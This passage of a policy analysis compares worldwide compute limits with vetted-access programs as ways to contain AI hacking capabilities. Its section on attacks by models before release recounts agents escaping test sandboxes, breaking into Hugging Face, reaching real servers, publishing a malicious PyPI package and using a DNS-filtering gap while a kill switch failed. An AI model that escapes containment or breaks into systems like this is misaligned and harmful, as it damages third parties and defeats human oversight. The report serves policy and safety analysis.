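The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. A common method is to pick a level of ability, find later models that reached it with less compute, and fit a line through them, but often only a few models qualify. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check its results. Epoch AI adds that none of the estimates it reviewed fully captures improvements in the phases after pretraining.

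A limit would probably erode more slowly than the larger figures suggest. MIRI's figure of 60 measures catching up, which is easier when a stronger model already exists because a developer can train on its answers. In one early case, this produced a language model with 97% of the original's ability for 3% of the compute. A worldwide limit that stopped everyone would leave no stronger model to learn from.

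Scale may matter even more. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), 88% of the measured gains in efficiency, on a logarithmic scale, came from methods that help more as training runs get larger. If a limit stopped runs from growing and nobody found another method of this kind, only the other 12% would continue. Efficiency would then grow by a factor of about 1.09 a year, down from the paper's total of 2.1, and the limit in the example would hold for more than 25 years. This is an extreme case. The paper extrapolates from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the models it draws conclusions about, and it doesn't count gains from better data, which Epoch AI considers a major source of progress.

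Recent evidence suggests that the older estimates of k may be too low. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict text from the company's own codebase. Their predictions have improved about seven times as fast since early 2026 as they did from 2022 through 2025. More compute may explain some of this, but if better methods explain much of it, k has risen.

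A limit therefore slows progress without stopping it. The compute used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. If k is 3, the two trends together are equivalent to a 15-fold increase in compute each year, and a limit would reduce this to threefold. On a logarithmic scale, that removes about 60% of the growth, or about 40% if k is 10.

Cheaper chips don't change how many FLOP a model needs, so they don't weaken the limit, but they do make it easier to break the limit in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chip performance for the same money improves about 1.3-fold a year, in addition to the gains from better methods.

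Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up, but eventually they couldn't verify compliance. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities, can do very roughly 2.5 × 10^23 useful operations in a year. An ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only that much after 5.4 years if k is 3, or after 2.6 years if k is 10. Barnett also warns that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small clusters, which would make the limit unverifiable sooner. This is why the draft restricts research as well as compute, though free societies would find the research restrictions the hardest part to accept.

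### Attacks by models that had no users yet

Several times in 2026, models broke into real systems before any customer had used them. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported that two OpenAI employees later said the agents had created a message board where they posted information about vulnerabilities, which helped them break in.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and disclosed three escapes in July and August. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that an outside testing partner had misconfigured the network isolation. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 scanned public internet addresses and reached real servers, and a malicious package ended up in PyPI, the public library of Python code. The two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. This rate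 of escape is low, but developers run a very large number of such tests.

On August 18, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be rated Critical as evidence of growing risk. The company also delayed Astra's release. In the meantime, vetted defenders got GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was rated only High.

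The second pause followed a smaller incident on September 20. A research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later. But the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest models, and stopped running them with tools, until October 1. ChatGPT's users weren't affected. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reported.

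These incidents show that harm doesn't come only from use by outsiders. No identity check could have prevented them, because they didn't involve anyone applying for access. They are a particular problem for access programs because a developer has to test how well a model can hack before deciding who should have it, and some of the escapes happened during such tests.

The incidents are weaker evidence for a compute limit. A limit low enough to rule out these models would have prevented them, but so would working network isolation, which costs far less and is the approach OpenAI has chosen. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Like a compute limit, this requirement applies during training, but it depends on the quality of the safeguards rather than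 the number of FLOP.

### The exchange over limits on capability

In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limiting what models can do instead of the compute that goes into them. He proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Roughly, a model that gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers would agree not to go below a certain figure until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in their call for limits on November 30, but didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

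Limiting perplexity has one clear advantage over limiting compute. If a developer finds a training method that needs a tenth of the compute, it can train a much better model under a compute limit, but a perplexity limit would still stop it at the same perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from the research group METR who called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

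However, perplexity is easier to manipulate than compute. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example: a model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would need to read the developer's training code and data to catch subtler ones. Inspectors can at least estimate compute by counting chips.

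Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity takes no account of reinforcement learning. As Lorica summarizes the objection, companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. This omission is serious for hacking, because models learn much of their skill at writing code through reinforcement learning.

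Larsen and colleagues also worry about unused progress: if companies keep discovering better methods during a limit, someone could steal them, or a company could jump ahead as soon as the limit ends. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because even a temporary delay gives people more time. The same applies to a compute limit, but the delay helps cybersecurity only if defenders install fixes during it.

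Amodei published a different plan on the same day as Altman and Brockman. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits on AI that improves AI. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, and may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, as Landymore reports. Better protection of weights against theft would help any access program.

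In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says this is far too little. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, longer than the American lead over China, so he wants a pause followed by an international deal, with the MIRI draft as one option. His argument is about losing control of AI, but his point about China also applies to hacking. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

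### The two measures compared

| | Vetted access | Compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One company can start a program within weeks | Countries must first agree and find the chips |
| Coverage | Outside users of one developer's hosted models | New models in every country that joins, but no existing ones |
| Cost to defenders | Rejected and late applicants lose out | Every defender goes without stronger models |
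| Verifiability | Outsiders can check files, but not hidden copies or secret use | Large data centers are hard to hide, small and scattered training runs are easier |
| Durability | Until someone else has an equal model, under five months for Mythos Preview's exploit writing | Perhaps one to four years for a tenfold limit, if k is between 2 and 10 |

Vetted access can start much sooner than a compute limit. Anthropic could give Mythos Preview to selected defenders as soon as the model was ready. A worldwide limit would need a treaty between rival countries, and companies would keep training until it took effect. A national limit would be faster, but American companies are no longer the only ones that can produce a model like Mythos Preview.

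The effect on defenders is harder to compare. Under a compute limit, OpenAI might never have had a model that could find the 588 unknown Linux flaws GPT-6 Cyber found, but attackers wouldn't have had an equally good model to look for them either. That trade is fair for a water utility that can't patch quickly, but bad for a cloud company that can fix a flaw on all its servers in a day.

A compute limit is easier to verify while frontier training still needs thousands of chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, and few factories make the chips. Barnett compares the necessary inspections to those under nuclear arms treaties, which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted despite deep distrust, even though the checks were intrusive. But military data centers would be a difficult exception, and he thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept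 such inspections today.

The two measures can work together. An access program can control the use of existing hosted models, which a compute limit would not affect, and a limit can delay the stronger models that would make defenders start again. Governments could also prepare for a limit without adopting one. Barnett recommends tracking chips, building location checks into new ones and keeping chip production concentrated, which would cost relatively little now.

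A less burdensome combination would use compute as Heim and Koessler suggested, to decide which models need testing. Any developer that trained a model above a set amount of compute would have to test its hacking skills in a properly sealed environment, and restrict access if the tests showed it was dangerous. This would cover containment, which access programs don't address, without restricting harmless models. In countries that adopted it, the rule would also cover developers of open-weight models, who could comply only by keeping a dangerous model's weights private.

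How much a full limit would add depends on how defenders used the extra time. At the pace of last summer and autumn, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws that Anthropic had already reported by November. If the next generation of models needs ten times more compute than the limit allows, the limit would delay it by about two years if k is 3, or one year if k is 10. To finish patching before it arrived, maintainers would have to work nearly twice as fast in the first case and nearly four times as fast in the second. Meanwhile, anyone with a copy of GLM-5.3 could keep looking for the same flaws.
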